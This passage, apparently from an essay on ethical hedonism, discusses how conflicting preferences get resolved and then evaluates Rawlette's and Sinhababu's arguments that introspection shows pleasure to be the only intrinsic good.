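There is also no reason to expect the charges to add up to one evaluation function. They change with a person's condition, as the taste of salt does for rats, and they can conflict. Sotala thinks that people resolve conflicts by thinking about a question until one answer feels right, which may weaken the feelings that favored other answers. The order in which Ana considers two dilemmas could then affect her answers to both. She might have ended up with a different ranking, even if she made no mistake in reaching the one she has.

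### Can introspection show that pleasure is good?

A hedonist can accept nearly all of this evidence and keep V as an account only of goodness. But she then loses the traditional argument that pleasure is the only good because it is the only thing we want for its own sake. Two recent philosophers have looked for a replacement in the experience of pleasure itself.

In *The Feeling of Value* (2016), Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that some experiences have a quality we can describe accurately only by calling it good or bad. On her view, a scientist listing the qualities of human experience could record colours and smells without evaluating them, but to describe what delight and relief have in common, she would have to write "good". Rawlette holds that "intrinsic goodness" means this quality, so for her pleasure is good by definition.

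G. E. Moore objected to such definitions because we can understand what pleasure is and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Rawlette answers that "good" has several senses. When we doubt whether a pleasure is good, we may be thinking of its bad effects or the bad character it reveals. It would be much stranger to say that a pleasant feeling is bad in itself in every way.

This reply is a fair defense of the claim that pleasure is good, but it gives less support to the claim that nothing else is good, which her definition also implies. Someone who says that knowledge is good in itself, even when nobody enjoys it, may be wrong but doesn't seem to be misusing the word "good". The scientist might also have written "feels good", which leaves open whether feeling good and being good are the same thing.

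Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, relies on evidence instead of a definition. His first argument is about which ways of forming beliefs we can trust:

1. A process is reliable to the extent that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Introspection, in the sense of attending to what an experience is like, reliably tells us that pleasure is good.
3. No other process produces moral beliefs reliably, unless it starts from moral beliefs that are already true.
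4. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

He supports the second premise by pointing out that introspection is reliable about other features of experience, such as the loudness of a sound. We should therefore expect it to be reliable about goodness too, just as Galileo could trust what his telescope showed of Jupiter's moons because it worked on distant things on Earth. He supports the third by appealing to disagreement and evolution. Many societies have thought it right to slaughter their neighbours, so whatever produces most moral beliefs must often go wrong. Evolution also favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true.

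The second premise is the weak point. People who attend to the same kind of pleasure disagree about whether they have found goodness in it or only a feeling that they like, whereas two people who hear the same bell can agree that it is loud, whatever else they believe. If disagreement makes our beliefs about killing suspect, it should also make us cautious here. Evolution raises a similar worry, since creatures that welcomed pleasure and avoided pain would have done well even if neither had any moral value. Sinhababu can answer that introspection has a good record elsewhere and our other moral faculties don't. But that record supports introspective beliefs about how pleasure feels. It supports the belief that pleasure is good only if goodness is part of how pleasure feels, which is the point in dispute.

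Sinhababu's second argument concerns what everyone should feel. He says good things are those that should please every possible being capable of moral feelings. A feeling is as it should be when it is accurate, just as the sight of a triangle is accurate when a triangle is there. The object of an accurate feeling must also be the same for everyone, or morality would vary from one culture to another. He thinks only resemblance can guarantee that the object is the same. A picture is accurate if it looks like its subject, and "vroom" is an accurate word for the noise of a car because it sounds like one. Pleasure resembles other pleasure, so pleasure is what should please everybody.

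But some feelings seem to be accurate without resembling their objects. Ana's fear of a bear is accurate if the bear is dangerous, whether or not the bear is afraid. If pleasure can represent something in the same way, her delight in Ben's honesty might be accurate because honesty is worth delighting in, even though honesty isn't a pleasure. Sinhababu would ask what makes honesty worth delighting in for every possible being. A defender of honesty needs an answer, but Sinhababu has so far shown only that resemblance would be one possible answer.

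Both philosophers think their arguments support counting everyone's pleasure. Sinhababu holds that equally strong pleasures are alike no matter who has them or when, so we should hope for them equally. This would justify ignoring who has a pleasure and when, but it would not provide the common unit needed to add up different people's pleasures.
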